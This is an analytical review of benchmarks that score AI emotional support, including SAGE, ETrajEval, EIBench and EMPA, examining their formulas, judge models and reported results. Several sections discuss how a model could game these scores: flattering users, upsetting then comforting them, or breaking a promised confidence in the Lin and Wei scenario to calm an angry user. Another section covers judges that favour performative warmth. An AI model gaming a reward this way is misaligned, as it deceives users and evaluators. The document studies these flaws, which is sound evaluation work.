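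The third measure, the Emotional Centroid Position (ECP), has two coordinates. The first is the average mood before each exchange, and the second is the average mood after it, which is the same as BEL. The difference between them is the last mood minus the first, divided by the number of exchanges, because the intermediate moods cancel. Tan and colleagues plot this difference and interpret it as the consistency of the user's emotions, but it is 0.30 / 3 = 0.10 for both of Xiaoyue's conversations, however consistent her mood was in between.

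| Measure | Mood falls to 0.30 and 0.25, then reaches 0.70 | Mood climbs through 0.50 and 0.60 to 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Final mood | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| BEL | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| ETV (working formula) | 0.081 | 0.050 |
| Difference between the ECP coordinates | 0.10 | 0.10 |

### What the causal adjustment assumes

A pessimistic person is likely to sound gloomy at turn five and again at turn six. Temperament may have produced both moods, so the first did not necessarily cause the second. Tan and colleagues want to measure the effect of one mood on the next with such stable influences removed. The ideal experiment would set the user's mood at random and observe what follows. Since this is impossible, they estimate the experiment's result from observations, using rules developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

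In practice, the program draws eight imagined earlier moods from a bell curve instead of using the mood it estimated at the previous turn. It describes each one in words, such as "a somewhat negative emotion", and gives the reader model this description with the conversation. The reader model judges the user's latest message once for each imagined mood, and the average of the eight judgments becomes the estimate for the current turn.

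This removes the influence of temperament only if three conditions hold. First, temperament may affect the user's moods but must not directly affect the thoughts that connect one mood to the next, which is hard to believe of a pessimist. Second, the same mood and conversation history must always lead to the same thought. Third, the bell curve must be a reasonable estimate of how the user felt. Its width grows over the conversation to reflect increasing uncertainty, but its centre follows the assumed fade towards neutral even when the user has just received an upsetting email.

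Every tested model gets the same curve, so even if it inflates recovery overall, it does not obviously favour any of them.

The practical gain from the adjustment is small. Tan and colleagues tested the reader model on everyday conversations that people had labelled as positive or negative. The adjustment raised its accuracy from 89.6% to 89.8% in English and from 72.2% to 74.9% in Chinese. GPT-4o scored higher in both languages without any adjustment, at 90.9% and 76.6%. More accurate labelling also wouldn't show that the causal assumptions hold.

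Even a perfect adjustment for the effect of one mood on the next would not isolate the effect of the tested model, because some users might have felt better after 40 turns with anybody. Comparing the model with a partner that gives only neutral replies would show how much of the recovery happens anyway. The same control would be useful for SAGE.

### Progress between anchors

A final mood score of 50 might be an excellent result with a furious customer but a disappointing one with someone who was only a little nervous, so EIBench gives every scenario its own scale.

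Zhu and colleagues track two scores from 0 to 100. One measures the intensity of the user's negative emotion, where lower is better. The other measures the state of the relationship, meaning how willing the user is to trust the model and keep talking, where higher is better. They separate the scores because calming someone down is different from earning their trust.

Each scenario has three fixed points, or anchors, on both scales: where the user starts, where a realistic success would end, and where a clear failure would end. The start is worth 0, success +1 and failure −1. If the user has moved towards success, the score on that scale is

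(final − start) / (success − start)

If the user has moved towards failure, it is

−(final − start) / (failure − start)

Results beyond an anchor count as +1 or −1, and the score for the conversation is the average of the two scales.

In an example with invented anchors, a customer demands a refund after the deadline. His negative emotion starts at 75, with success at 45 and failure at 95. The relationship starts at 20, with success at 50 and failure at 0. If his negative emotion ends at 60, it has fallen by 15 of the 30 points needed, which is worth 0.5. If the relationship ends at 26, it has gained 6 of the 30 points needed, which is worth 0.2. The conversation scores the average, 0.35.

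Now suppose his negative emotion falls to 60 because he has given up on the company, and the relationship drops to 10. The first scale still gives 0.5, but the second gives −0.5, so the score is 0, whereas a single mood score would have shown an improvement.

The simulated user changes the two numbers after every reply, normally by no more than eight points. It must first identify its most pressing unmet need, then check whether the reply addressed that need and added anything new. Its instructions make a strategy less effective after the second or third use. This discourages validation loops, in which a model keeps acknowledging feelings and nothing else changes. The instructions also penalise lecturing, long replies and phrases typical of AI, so the numbers partly reflect writing style. Like SAGE's, the score uses only the final state, while Zhu and colleagues use the changes along the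 way for training.

Gemini 3.1 Pro proposes the anchors using a guide that ties each range of scores to visible behaviour. For example, a score between 41 and 60 on negative emotion means the user is visibly upset and pushes back. A second model then checks that the success anchor is achievable.

The position of the anchors affects the score. In the refund example, success is 30 points away from the starting emotion and failure is 20 points away. If one customer improves by 10 points and another gets worse by 10, their scores are +0.33 and −0.50. Their average change is zero, but their average score is −0.08. A slightly negative average in EIBench therefore doesn't prove that users ended in a worse state on average.

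### Four kinds of scene

Most tests of emotional support begin with a person who has had bad luck and wants comfort. EIBench covers a wider range of scenes and sorts them into four types, based on whether the model mainly has to manage the user's feelings or its own conduct, and whether the situation comes from the user's side or the model's.

| Scene | Example | A realistic success |
|---|---|---|
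| Support | A woman laid off after eight years cannot face telling her family | She feels heard and is less distressed |
| Defence | A customer demands a refund after the deadline | The model keeps to the limit, and the customer is calmer and still talking |
| Repair | The model plays a partner who forgot an anniversary | It acknowledges the mistake, and some trust returns |
| Charm | The model plays a new student meeting a reserved roommate | The roommate becomes less guarded and more willing to talk |

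The meaning of the two scales depends on the scene. Negative emotion is mostly sadness or despair in support scenes, anger in defence and repair scenes, and wariness or boredom in charm scenes.

Defence is the least familiar type because the model is not supposed to give the user what he wants. Zhu and colleagues therefore define success as leaving the customer less frustrated and willing to continue, even if he is unhappy with the refusal.

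In EIBench's version of the refund scene, the customer asks for his money back 35 days after the purchase, although the limit is 14 days, and threatens to leave bad reviews. A small model, Qwen3-8B, restated the policy almost word for word each time. The customer ended with a negative emotion of 91 and a relationship of 8, for a score of −0.81. After training on EIBench, the same model asked what had gone wrong, learned that a feature was missing, and offered to report the problem and credit the customer for the time he had lost. This time he ended with a negative emotion of 52 and a relationship of 58, for a score of +0.38. The benchmark counted this as progress even though a negative emotion of 52 is still in the "visibly upset" range.

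### Questioning the model

A very different approach is to give the model itself a psychological questionnaire during the conversation. In *Turn-by-Turn Behavior Monitoring in LM-Guided Psychotherapy*, Chedalla, Ali and colleagues (2025) showed Llama 3.3 70B one message at a time from 19 emotional support conversations in ESConv, the dataset of conversations between people. After each message, the model filled in the Emotional Intelligence Scale, which has 33 self-report items rated from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 165. They repeated this 12 times per message, with the items in different orders, and did the same with 17 synthetic customer service conversations for comparison.

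The model's average score varied much more from one message to the next in the emotional conversations than in customer service, with standard deviations of 13.2 and 4.0 points. The score tended to rise when the supporter expressed understanding or the user said thank you, and to fall when the user was cynical, for example when one wrote that people in general are "so selfish".

Chedalla and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire is a valid indicator of the model's empathetic behaviour. Their experiment cannot show this, because Llama wrote none of the replies. Two different people wrote the supportive message before a rise in the score and the cynical remark before a fall. The experiment measured only how Llama's description of itself changed after these messages.

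Some of the changes may also be noise. The researchers looked for patterns at messages where the average score changed by more than 5 points. With 12 runs per message and a typical spread of 11.4 points between runs, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 4.7, so a 5-point change could easily be chance. The changes they list are larger, from 8 to 34 points, and the biggest are unlikely to be chance.

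A more basic problem with the questionnaire as a measure of control is that a guarded user who distrusts everyone would tend to lower the score whatever the model did, and a cheerful user would tend to raise it. The model's self-reported score could also stay high while the user became steadily more distressed.

A questionnaire can track the user's emotional state if its questions are about the user. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026) describes an automated auditor that fills in two established scales, one for positive and negative feelings and one for stress, according to how a simulated help-seeker feels at that point in the conversation. The auditor scores each item in a separate request, so its answer to one cannot influence the next. *AttuneBench* (2026) is based on conversations with human participants, who answer questions themselves, including whether the model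 adjusted after they reacted or clarified something. Their answers are much closer to a measure of control than a model's opinion of its own emotional skills.

### High scores for the wrong reasons

Each of the scores that follow the user's emotional state can be high even when the support is poor. The easiest way to raise the end point is to tell people what they want to hear. Some SAGE users want to be told that they did nothing wrong, and agreeing with them should lift their mood whether or not they are right. A high final score could therefore reflect either a fair verdict or flattery.

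BEL favours early comfort, because a mood that rises at the first reply counts at every later turn. If a model immediately raises a user's mood to 0.6 and keeps it there for ten turns, its BEL is 0.60. If another model spends five turns on a difficult subject while her mood stays at 0.3, and her mood is then 0.8 for five turns, its BEL is only 0.55, although she ends the conversation feeling considerably better. BEL can therefore reward repeated validation over a conversation that makes progress. ETV has nearly the opposite fault, since a model could raise it by upsetting the user and then comforting her.

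In EIBench, the risk is greatest in the defence scenes, because the score includes only the user's emotion and the relationship, not whether the model kept its limit. In one scenario, Lin is furious with her friend Sam and wants Wei, played by the tested model, to drop Sam from a weekend plan. Wei knows that Sam's mother is in hospital but has promised not to tell anyone. If Wei agrees to drop Sam, Lin's anger should fall and her trust should rise. The simulator playing Lin cannot object that Wei has betrayed Sam, because Wei's obligations appear only in the tested model's instructions.

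There is little sign so far that models exploit this. All 15 models that Zhu and colleagues tested averaged below zero in the defence scenes, and in sampled conversations the models tended to be too rigid or to fall back on polite templates. But a model trained to maximise the score might learn to give in, because that is easier than being firm and kind. A separate judge given Wei's obligations could check each conversation for broken limits, and the score could then exclude any calm that the model achieved by breaking them.

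## EMPA's score: direction, effort and stability

SAGE, ETrajEval and EIBench score a conversation mainly by how the user feels. EMPA's score also depends on what kind of support the user needs, so the same reply can count as progress with one person and a setback with another. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Echo-N1* while developing a companion chatbot at the company NatureSelect. They based it on mechanics, where a force does useful work only to the extent that it pushes in the right direction. In EMPA, the reply is the force and the user's distress is the resistance.

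### The starting deficit

Before the conversation begins, a judge model reads the persona card and gives nine ratings from 0 to 3, three each for the user's cognitive, affective and proactive needs (proactive needs are called "motivational" on the cards). A fixed key converts the ratings into negative points, because the method treats an unmet need as a shortfall from zero.

The table applies the key to someone in Xiaoyue's position, with invented ratings.

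| What the judge rates | Points per level | Rating | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive: complexity of the situation | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Cognitive: depth of understanding needed | −2 | 2 | −4 |
| Cognitive: priority for the user | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Affective: intensity of the emotion | −2 | 3 | −6 |
| Affective: how hidden the emotion is | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Affective: priority for the user | −3 | 2 | −6 |
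| Proactive: loss of the ability to act | −2 | 2 | −4 |
| Proactive: how far her core values are at stake | −4 | 2 | −8 |
| Proactive: priority for the user | −3 | 2 | −6 |

Adding up each group gives a deficit of (−6, −12, −18). These are coordinates in a three-dimensional space, where (0, 0, 0) stands for a user with no unmet needs. Her distance from that point is √(6² + 12² + 18²), or about 22.4. EMPA uses this distance to measure how difficult she is to help.

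Hidden emotions and threatened values carry the most points in EMPA, on the assumption that they determine whether support can reach the user at all. For example, a model cannot acknowledge a feeling that the user has hidden.

### Marking the replies

During the conversation, the judge marks the tested model's recent replies on the same three axes. It marks progress and regression separately, so one reply can receive both credit and a penalty on the same axis.

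| Axis | Progress: +1 | Progress: +3 | Regression: −2 | Severe regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | States the user's main point accurately | Changes how she understands the problem | Misses the point or buries it in rhetoric | Badly misreads her or denies her experience (−4) |
| Affective | Accepts a feeling she has expressed | Recognises a feeling she has not expressed | Uses the wrong tone or a stock phrase | Judges her feelings or keeps repeating the phrase (−5) |
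| Proactive | Affirms something she has done | Renews her motivation or removes a psychological barrier | Lectures or offers empty encouragement | Denies the value of her goals (−5) |

EMPA gives three points for the higher level of progress because its designers consider changing someone's view of a problem a much bigger achievement than understanding it. It deducts more for regression than it gives for progress because a hurtful reply damages trust and makes later progress harder. A severe cognitive error loses slightly fewer points than a severe error of the other two kinds, since a user can correct a misunderstanding more easily than she can recover from an insult to her feelings or goals.

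The judge's instructions warn it against generous marking and tell it to penalise performative empathy on all three axes at once.

Gemini 2.5 Pro is EMPA's judge. Zhang and colleagues tested how well it judges empathy while developing Echo-N1. Given two replies, it chose the one marked as better in their reference labels 89% of the time on one set of conversations and 92% on another. A choice counted only if Gemini made it again with the replies in the opposite order. However, Gemini needed instructions thousands of words or word fragments long, and its accuracy collapsed when the researchers shortened them. The test also required only a choice between two replies, whereas EMPA requires six marks that mean the same thing for different users.

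### From marks to effective work

The marks for a reply form an action vector, with one number for each axis. To find how much the reply helped, EMPA measures how far it moves the user along the straight line from her current state to zero. If P is her current deficit and v is the action vector, the effective work is

ΔE = v · (−P / ‖P‖)

Here ‖P‖ is her distance from zero. For the example user, −P / ‖P‖ is (6, 12, 18) divided by 22.4, or about (0.27, 0.53, 0.80). These numbers are the weights on the three marks, so a proactive point counts three times as much for her as a cognitive one.

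Suppose the tested model writes, "You gave up a salary because you wanted to do investigative reporting, and a month of flat scores hasn't changed that. No wonder you're worn out." The judge decides that this states her point, accepts her tiredness and renews her motivation, and it marks the reply (1, 1, 3). The effective work is

0.27 × 1 + 0.53 × 1 + 0.80 × 3 ≈ 3.2

Another model writes, "Flat scores usually mean you're rereading when you should be doing timed papers. You need more discipline." The judge gives this reply one cognitive point for understanding the problem and takes off two proactive points for lecturing. The marks are (1, 0, −2), so the reply's effective work is 0.27 − 1.60, or about −1.3. For a user with the opposite needs, (−18, −12, −6), the same marks would give about +0.3.

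A third model replies with an elaborate display of sympathy. The judge penalises it as performative on every axis, with marks of (−2, −2, −2). The reply's effective work is about −3.2, enough to cancel that of the good reply.

EMPA then adds the marks to the deficit. The good reply leaves the user's state at (−5, −11, −15), which is 19.3 from zero, while the lecture would leave it at (−5, −12, −20), which is 23.9 from zero. The direction she needs also changes slightly, so EMPA recalculates it before the next judgement.

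Alignment is a separate measure, the cosine of the angle between the action vector and the needed direction. It is 1 when the reply pushes straight towards zero, 0 when it pushes sideways and −1 when it pushes directly away. The good reply has an alignment of 0.97 and the lecture −0.60.

*MAPO* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a method for training models in EMPA's environment, uses the reduction in distance instead of the effective work. For the good reply the two are almost the same, at 3.19 and 3.21. Over a conversation, the total effective work is never smaller than the total reduction in distance and is usually larger, because sideways movement leaves the user further from zero without reducing the effective work.

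As a result, a model can raise its score slightly by doing harm and then repairing it. If a reply takes two affective points from the example user and the next two replies each give one back, she ends where she started, but the three turns contribute −1.07, +0.59 and +0.57, which total +0.09. ETrajEval's ETV measure has a similar flaw, though the gain in EMPA is very small.

### The judge marks a reply before the user answers it

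EMPA's user state is a running total of the judge's marks, and the judge must quote evidence for each mark from the tested model's reply. In SAGE, by contrast, the simulated user reports how a reply made her feel, and ETrajEval estimates the user's mood from what she writes.

This matters more because the judge may score a reply before the user has responded to it. If the judge scores every turn, it rates each reply on its likely effect, but if it scores several turns together, it has the user's reactions to all but the last reply.

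If the example user answers the reply about investigative reporting with "You sound like my old careers adviser," the judge has already recorded that the reply renewed her motivation, and her deficit has fallen. Her coldness may lead the judge to mark the next reply differently, but EMPA's published procedure has no step for correcting the earlier mark. In MAPO, Zhang and colleagues describe the judge as comparing a reply with the resulting emotional shift in the user, which would require the judge to wait for the user's answer.

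Zhang and colleagues give a good reason in *Echo-N1* to separate the judge from the simulated user. They argue that SAGE invites collusion between the two roles by having one model both write the user's messages and score the user's emotion. In their own system, the simulated user isn't given the scoring criteria. EMPA could keep the roles separate and still use the user's reaction by delaying each score one turn.

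Without that change, EMPA measures something between empathetic language and empathetic control. The judge considers the user's history, her needs and the conversation so far, which a test of isolated replies cannot do. But the claim that her state improved is based on how the judge expects her to respond.

### When a conversation counts as a success

A conversation succeeds if the total effective work passes a minimum and either the user's remaining deficit is close to zero or the model has kept pushing in the right direction throughout. EMPA includes the second alternative for people with deep trauma or strong resistance, whom a model might support well without resolving their distress.

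EMPA calls the minimum an energy gate, meant to exclude models that listen passively or that finish near zero by chance, without doing much. But the total work is never smaller than the reduction in distance, so a user who starts at 22.4 and finishes at 2 must have received at least 20.4 points of effective work. The gate therefore makes no difference for conversations that end near zero unless it is set higher than the distance covered.

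The gate matters more for the second route, although this route doesn't quite match the situation the designers describe. Only the judge's marks change the user's state, so a well-aligned reply almost always reduces her deficit, however traumatised she is. Her resistance can make the judge mark more strictly, but it cannot keep her state from changing after a reply the judge considered helpful. The second route mostly rewards models that made steady progress and ran out of turns. Publishing the number of successes by each route would show how much the overall success rate depends on the second.

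According to Zhang and colleagues, a tested model has up to 45 turns, and the conversation ends early as a failure if the user's state gets worse for five turns in a row.

### Combining nine measures

A success rate cannot distinguish a quick success from a slow one, so EMPA ranks models by a composite called EPM-Q. It first averages three measures for each of outcome, efficiency and stability, and then combines the averages:

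EPM-Q = 0.4 × outcome + 0.2 × efficiency + 0.4 × stability

| Part | Measure | What it is | How EMPA scales it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Relative distance improvement | Reduction in the deficit as a share of the starting deficit | −1 becomes 0 and +1 becomes 100 |
| Outcome | Total effective work | Sum of the work over the conversation | 100 means it equals the starting distance |
| Outcome | Net score | Sum of all the marks on the three axes | 100 means it equals 1.2 times the starting distance |
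| Efficiency | Empathy density | Total work divided by the number of turns | 100 means 3.46 points per turn |
| Efficiency | Effective projection | Average work per turn | 100 means 3.46 points per turn |
| Efficiency | Path tortuosity | Length of the route taken, divided by the straight line from start to finish | 3 becomes 0 and 1 becomes 100 |
| Stability | Positive energy ratio | Share of turns with positive work | Percentage |
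| Stability | Average alignment | Average cosine | −1 becomes 0 and +1 becomes 100 |
| Stability | Penalty rate | Average penalty for inappropriate replies | 3 becomes 0 and 0 becomes 100 |

For Claude 4.6 Opus, which leads the ranking, the three averages are 113.0, 121.4 and 94.3. Multiplying each by its weight and adding the results gives 45.2 + 24.3 + 37.7 = 107.2. The composite can exceed 100 because four of the nine measures have no upper limit.

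Some of the nine overlap. Empathy density and effective projection are the same quantity by definition, since total work divided by the number of turns is the average work per turn. Their published values differ by a few points for most models, so the code probably calculates them slightly differently. Together, the two measures make up two thirds of the efficiency score.

The net score counts every point equally, regardless of direction, though the rest of the method depends on direction. As a result, Seed 2.0 and Gemini 3 Pro tie on outcome at 104.1, even though Seed's users ended further from zero and it did less effective work. Seed's higher net score, 134.2 against Gemini's 113.9, makes up the difference. Dividing by 1.2 times the starting distance also gives different users different maximums. Removing the example user's deficit exactly would give a net score of 134, while doing the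 same for someone with a need on only one axis would give 83.

Path tortuosity compares the conversation's route with a straight line to wherever it ended. A model that steadily worsens the user's state therefore scores well, because its path is nearly straight. Qwen 3 8B, last in the ranking, scored 85.0 on this measure, above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 81.4. Tortuosity contributed nearly half of Qwen's 12.2 overall points.

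### Are the axes and weights justified?

EMPA sets its three axes at right angles so that progress on one doesn't hide a lack of progress on another. But it also describes the three kinds of empathy as related, and reports that some models provoke resistance by trying to motivate users before acknowledging their feelings. If so, the value of a proactive reply depends on what has already happened on the affective axis, and independent axes can represent this only through the judge's marks.

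The rule on performative empathy also links the axes, because a single fault automatically loses points on all three. The designers could check how independent the axes are by correlating the marks already collected. Strong correlations would mean that the distance counts some of the same need several times.

The designers set the points in the two keys by reasoning about conversations. They give arguments for each choice, such as that emotional harm is harder to repair, but they don't derive the numbers from what happened to real people. It is reasonable to penalise a severe insult more than a clumsy phrase, but their arguments don't show that the penalty should be −5 rather than −4 or −8.

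One of their arguments also conflicts with the formula. They say that hidden emotions and threatened values multiply difficulty, because these can block support altogether, but the key adds them to the other ratings. The score can therefore reward something the user barely wants. Suppose her emotions are intense and deeply hidden, but emotional support has no priority for her. Her affective deficit is −6 − 12 + 0, or −18. If being understood is her highest priority and the other two cognitive ratings are moderate, her cognitive deficit is −4 − 4 − 9, or −17. EMPA would then give slightly more credit for exploring her feelings than for understanding her problem. A therapist might defend that choice, but it fits poorly with a score that is supposed to follow the user's own priorities.

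The cognitive axis also has no rating with the largest weight. Its maximum deficit is 21 points, compared with 27 on each of the other two axes, so when all three needs are at their maximum, the needed direction points less toward cognitive help than toward the other two kinds.

The 40/20/40 split in the final score is harder to defend, because Zhang and colleagues, who invented the method, argued against using any single set of weights. Their paper, *Echo-N1*, recommends emphasising stability for crisis support, outcome for long-term companionship and efficiency for task-oriented counselling. But it also gives a 40/20/40 formula, which EMPA uses for its ranking.

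The choice of weights doesn't affect the top three places. Claude 4.6 Opus scores higher than Gemini 3 Pro on outcome, efficiency and stability, and Gemini 3 Pro scores higher than GPT-5.2 Pro on all three, so any positive weights would leave them in that order. Lower in the ranking, equal weights would raise Qwen 3 235B to 88.3, moving it ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 87.2.

### A ceiling that models pass

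The efficiency measures use 3.46 as the maximum effective work per turn. This is √(2² + 2² + 2²), which is the maximum only if a model can earn at most two points on each axis. The published key allows three, so the true maximum is √27, or about 5.20, and an efficiency measure can reach 150. The three highest-ranked models all score above 100 on empathy density.

The ceiling is easy to correct, and doing so would lower every model's efficiency score by the same proportion on two of the three measures. Claude's result is harder to explain. Its density of 139.0 corresponds to about 4.8 points per turn. Because Claude made positive progress in only 91.5% of its turns, those turns would have had to average about 5.3 points. The maximum under the key is 5.2, which requires the highest mark on every axis and a user whose three needs are equally large.

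The discrepancy is small, but it means the published definitions, the key and the results cannot all belong to the same version of the score. EMPA's released code keeps its rubrics in a folder labelled version 2, which suggests that an earlier key existed. In MAPO, Zhang and colleagues limit the change on each axis to between −2 and 2. That range would explain the ceiling of 3.46 but would make Claude's result even harder to explain. Running the released scoring code on saved conversations would show which rules produced the ranking.

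Qwen3-32B also has two very different scores. EMPA reports 14.8, while Zhang and colleagues report 68.9 before any of their training, with 19 of the 30 scenarios passed. Their figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet match EMPA's exactly, so the scale seems to be the same. Qwen3-32B can answer with or without a separate reasoning step, and a difference in that setting might explain the gap. The gap of 54 points is larger than the one between GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, and neither score should be used until someone explains it.

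### Where is zero?

Relative distance improvement runs from −1, where the deficit has doubled, to +1, where it has disappeared. EMPA converts this to a scale from 0 to 100, so 50 means no change. GPT-4o's score of 18.7 therefore means that the average user's deficit grew by about 63%, not that it shrank by 18.7%.

The seven lowest-ranked models all score below 50, so their users ended with larger deficits on average. EMPA's designers, however, describe Llama 3.1 8B as the only model with a negative effect. Their description would make more sense if the scores were ordinary percentages, but GPT-5.2 Pro's results count against that. Its score of 97.7 would mean that it removed 97.7% of the deficit while doing only 95.5% of the necessary work, which is impossible because the work can never be smaller than the reduction. On the published scale, 97.7 means a reduction of 95.4%, which is below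 the 95.5% for work.

The composite has a similar problem. Suppose a model's replies are so bland that the judge gives zero for everything. The model gets 50 for distance improvement because its users don't change, and 100 for the penalty rate because it never does harm. If an average alignment of zero counts as neutral, it also gets 50 for alignment. Its EPM-Q would then be about 27, or up to 33 depending on how the code handles tortuosity for a route of no length.

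GPT-4o scored 33.7 and Doubao 1.5 scored 30.2, close to what this useless model would receive. The three lowest models scored from 12 to 15, well below it. A score of 50 is therefore much less than half as good as 100, and ratios between EPM-Q scores have no clear meaning. Subtracting the score of a real model that gives deliberately neutral replies would give the scale a more natural zero point.

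### How hard are the 30 scenarios?

EMPA classifies its 30 published scenarios as 5 extreme, 11 hard, 10 medium and 4 easy, so 16 of them, or 53%, are hard or extreme. It reports that share as 86.7%, which is correct only if it includes the medium scenarios.

The difficulty categories are relative to the average starting distance, which is 32.3 with a standard deviation of 4.5. "Hard" means above that average, and "extreme" means more than one standard deviation above it. A normal distribution would put about 5 of 30 scenarios in the extreme group, 10 in hard, 10 in medium and 5 in easy. EMPA's counts are almost identical, so they provide little evidence that the designers chose unusually difficult cases.

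The starting distances are better evidence that the set is a stress test. The greatest possible distance is 43.6, and the average is about three quarters of that. The example user, with strong feelings and her central values at stake, starts at only 22.4 and would count as easy, as does everyone below 27.8. Half of the 30 users also have a high empathy threshold, which the starting distance doesn't include. EMPA can therefore reasonably call the set a stress test, though the distances depend on the same hand-chosen points as the rest of the score.

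## Testing whether warm language can fool the score

EMPA's judge scores the tested model's words, so a good imitation of support might score as well as support that works. Zhang and colleagues checked this with two experiments, both of which measure the effective work of a single reply. The persona flip keeps the reply but changes what the user needs, so the score should stay the same if it depends only on wording. The replacement test keeps the user and swaps the reply for an emotional but empty one, which should raise the score if warmth is rewarded.

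### The same reply for a different user

The persona flip used 251 replies from test conversations, all with positive effective work under the original persona card (2.61 on average). Zhang and colleagues then edited the cards. They kept the character and life story but changed some needs from high priority to low. They also added new likes and dislikes, such as a preference for everyday phrasing and a dislike of jargon or analytical conclusions.

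For Xiaoyue, the flip might make motivation a low priority and add that she hates it when people interpret her choices for her. The same reply, "You gave up a salary because you wanted to do investigative reporting," would then be worse than it was before the flip.

The score fell by 1.22 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.47), and it fell in 72.5% of the pairs. The median fall was only 0.17, so the half of the pairs with the largest falls must have lost an average of about 2.3 points or more. After the flip, the average reply still scored about 1.4, so the judge still rated it as helpful.

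EMPA's arithmetic could produce the small falls even if the judge gave the same marks. Changing the user's priorities changes her starting deficit, which changes how much each mark counts. For the example user with a deficit of (−6, −12, −18), the good reply marked (1, 1, 3) was worth 3.2. If the rating for her proactive priority drops from 2 to 0, her deficit becomes (−6, −12, −12), and the same marks are worth 3.0.

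Drops of more than two points are hard to produce this way, so the judge probably changed its marks in those cases. But Zhang and colleagues introduced the new priorities and the new dislikes together and don't separate their effects. A reply full of analysis would lose points with someone who dislikes analysis even if her priorities had stayed the same.

The design also makes a drop in score more likely than it should be. A judge model's scores vary somewhat from run to run, so some of the replies chosen for scoring above zero will have done so by chance. Scoring them again with the original card would probably lower their average a little, but the researchers don't report this control. The judge can also take points off for the added dislikes.

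A flip in the opposite direction would deal with both problems. The researchers could take replies that scored badly, such as a lecture about timed practice papers, and edit the card so that the user wants that kind of reply. The score should then rise. A judge that becomes harsher as the card lists more dislikes would pass the published test but fail this one.

### Platitudes, slogans and jargon

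In the replacement test, Zhang and colleagues replaced each of 98 replies with one of three kinds of performative empathy. In a reply to Xiaoyue, an emotional platitude might be "My heart aches for you, and I feel every bit of your pain." A slogan might be "Believe in yourself and nothing can stop you!" The third kind is over-interpretation in psychological jargon, such as "Your achievement-based self-schema is triggering an avoidance response."

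The score fell by 4.36 points on average (median 4.68), a large drop on a scale where the best possible reply is worth about 5.2. It fell in 80 of the 98 pairs (81.6%), stayed about the same in three and rose in 15. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the rises, but some of the original replies may have been even worse than the platitudes.

Much of this result is built into the scoring. Under the written rubric, the judge must penalise performative empathy on all three axes, and the listed faults include platitudes detached from the user's situation, formulaic encouragement and elaborate rhetoric without substance. Those faults closely match the three replacements. If the judge applies the smaller penalty on every axis and gives no credit, a replacement reply scores between −2 and −3.5, whatever the user needs. An original reply scoring between 0.9 and 2.4 points would then be enough to produce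 the average fall.

The test therefore mainly confirms that the judge follows its instructions. This is useful because language models don't always follow long instructions, but it doesn't show that the judge would detect kinds of empty warmth that the rubric doesn't describe.

The replacements are also crude. Most people would recognise "Believe in yourself and nothing can stop you!" as useless to Xiaoyue, and current models rarely write anything so bad. Swapping a reply changes its content as well as its tone. If a slogan replaces a question about why she quit, the score may fall because the question is gone, in which case the drop is weak evidence of how the judge treats warmth.

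Zhang and colleagues call the replacements "sycophancy attacks", but sycophancy usually means agreeing with people whether or not they are right, and none of the three kinds of replacement has to agree with anything. A more relevant attack on Xiaoyue's score would be a specific, well-written assurance that she was right to quit her job. Her card calls for that affirmation, so the judge might well give it full marks.

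### Removing parts of the score

Zhang and colleagues also ran an ablation study, in which researchers remove part of a system to see what that part contributes. They repeated both tests with two simpler scores. One keeps the rubric but replaces the vector calculation with a weighted sum of the marks. The paper describes the other score in two incompatible ways.

| Score | Flip: average change | Flip: pairs that fell | Flip: ties | Replacement: average change | Replacement: pairs that fell | Replacement: ties |
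|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full score | −1.22 | 72.5% | 3.2% | −4.36 | 81.6% | 3.1% |
| Rubric without vectors | −0.09 | 46.2% | 44.2% | −0.36 | 85.9% | 5.1% |
| Disputed variant | −0.25 | 29.1% | 52.2% | +1.65 | 25.5% | 4.1% |

Without the vector step, the average changes nearly vanish, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the step is necessary. But the scores with and without it may be on different scales. The rubric-only changes are about a fourteenth as large as the full score's in the flip test and a twelfth as large in the replacement test. A difference in scale alone would shrink both changes by the same factor, and these two factors are close. Dividing each average change by that score's usual spread would allow a fair comparison.

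The share of pairs whose score fell after the replacement doesn't depend on units, and it was slightly higher for the rubric alone than for the full score. The rubric therefore seems to make the score resistant to performative replies, and the vectors added no resistance in this test.

The vectors matter more in the flip. Without them, 44.2% of the scores didn't change when the user's needs did, which suggests that the judge often gave the same marks to the same words. The full score changed in almost every pair because its weights depend on the user's needs, but it didn't always move in the predicted direction. Excluding ties, the full score fell as predicted in 75% of pairs, compared with 83% for the rubric-only score.

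The disputed variant's score rose by an average of 1.65 points when a performative reply replaced the original. In the text, Zhang and colleagues describe this variant as the magnitude of the action vector, the overall size of the judge's marks regardless of direction. But their table gives the same numbers for an "LLM Judge (No-Rubric, Direct)", a language model that scores the reply without the rubric.

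The two descriptions lead to different conclusions. If the variant is magnitude, the rise could mean that the judge gave the performative replies large negative marks and was not fooled. Magnitude ignores minus signs, so a reply marked (−2, −2, −2) has a magnitude of 3.5, slightly more than the 3.3 of a good reply marked (1, 1, 3). If the variant is a judge without a rubric, the result would be direct evidence that an ordinary judge scores platitudes above real support.

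It seems more likely that Zhang and colleagues calculated magnitude, the size of the marks. One of the paper's graphs plots the change in magnitude for the replacement pairs, and unchanged marks would explain the high share of ties in the flip, but neither clue is decisive. If they did calculate magnitude, the result shows that it is a bad measure of support. Readers cannot use the result as evidence about judges without rubrics until Zhang and colleagues publish the prompt or correct the label.

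### What judge models tend to prefer

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on ordinary judges than EMPA does. It used pairs of replies that differed mainly in one feature, such as length, jargon, vagueness or flattery. A language model rewrote each reply to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Because both replies in a pair had been rewritten, the judge was less likely to be reacting to some other trace of rewriting, a risk that EMPA's replacement test does not guard against in this way.

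Three judge models chose the flattering reply about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. One of the three was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is also EMPA's judge. But the test used opinions on questions such as whether modern art is lazy, and the judges had no rubric warning them against flattery. The results show a tendency that EMPA's instructions have to overcome, but not whether they do.

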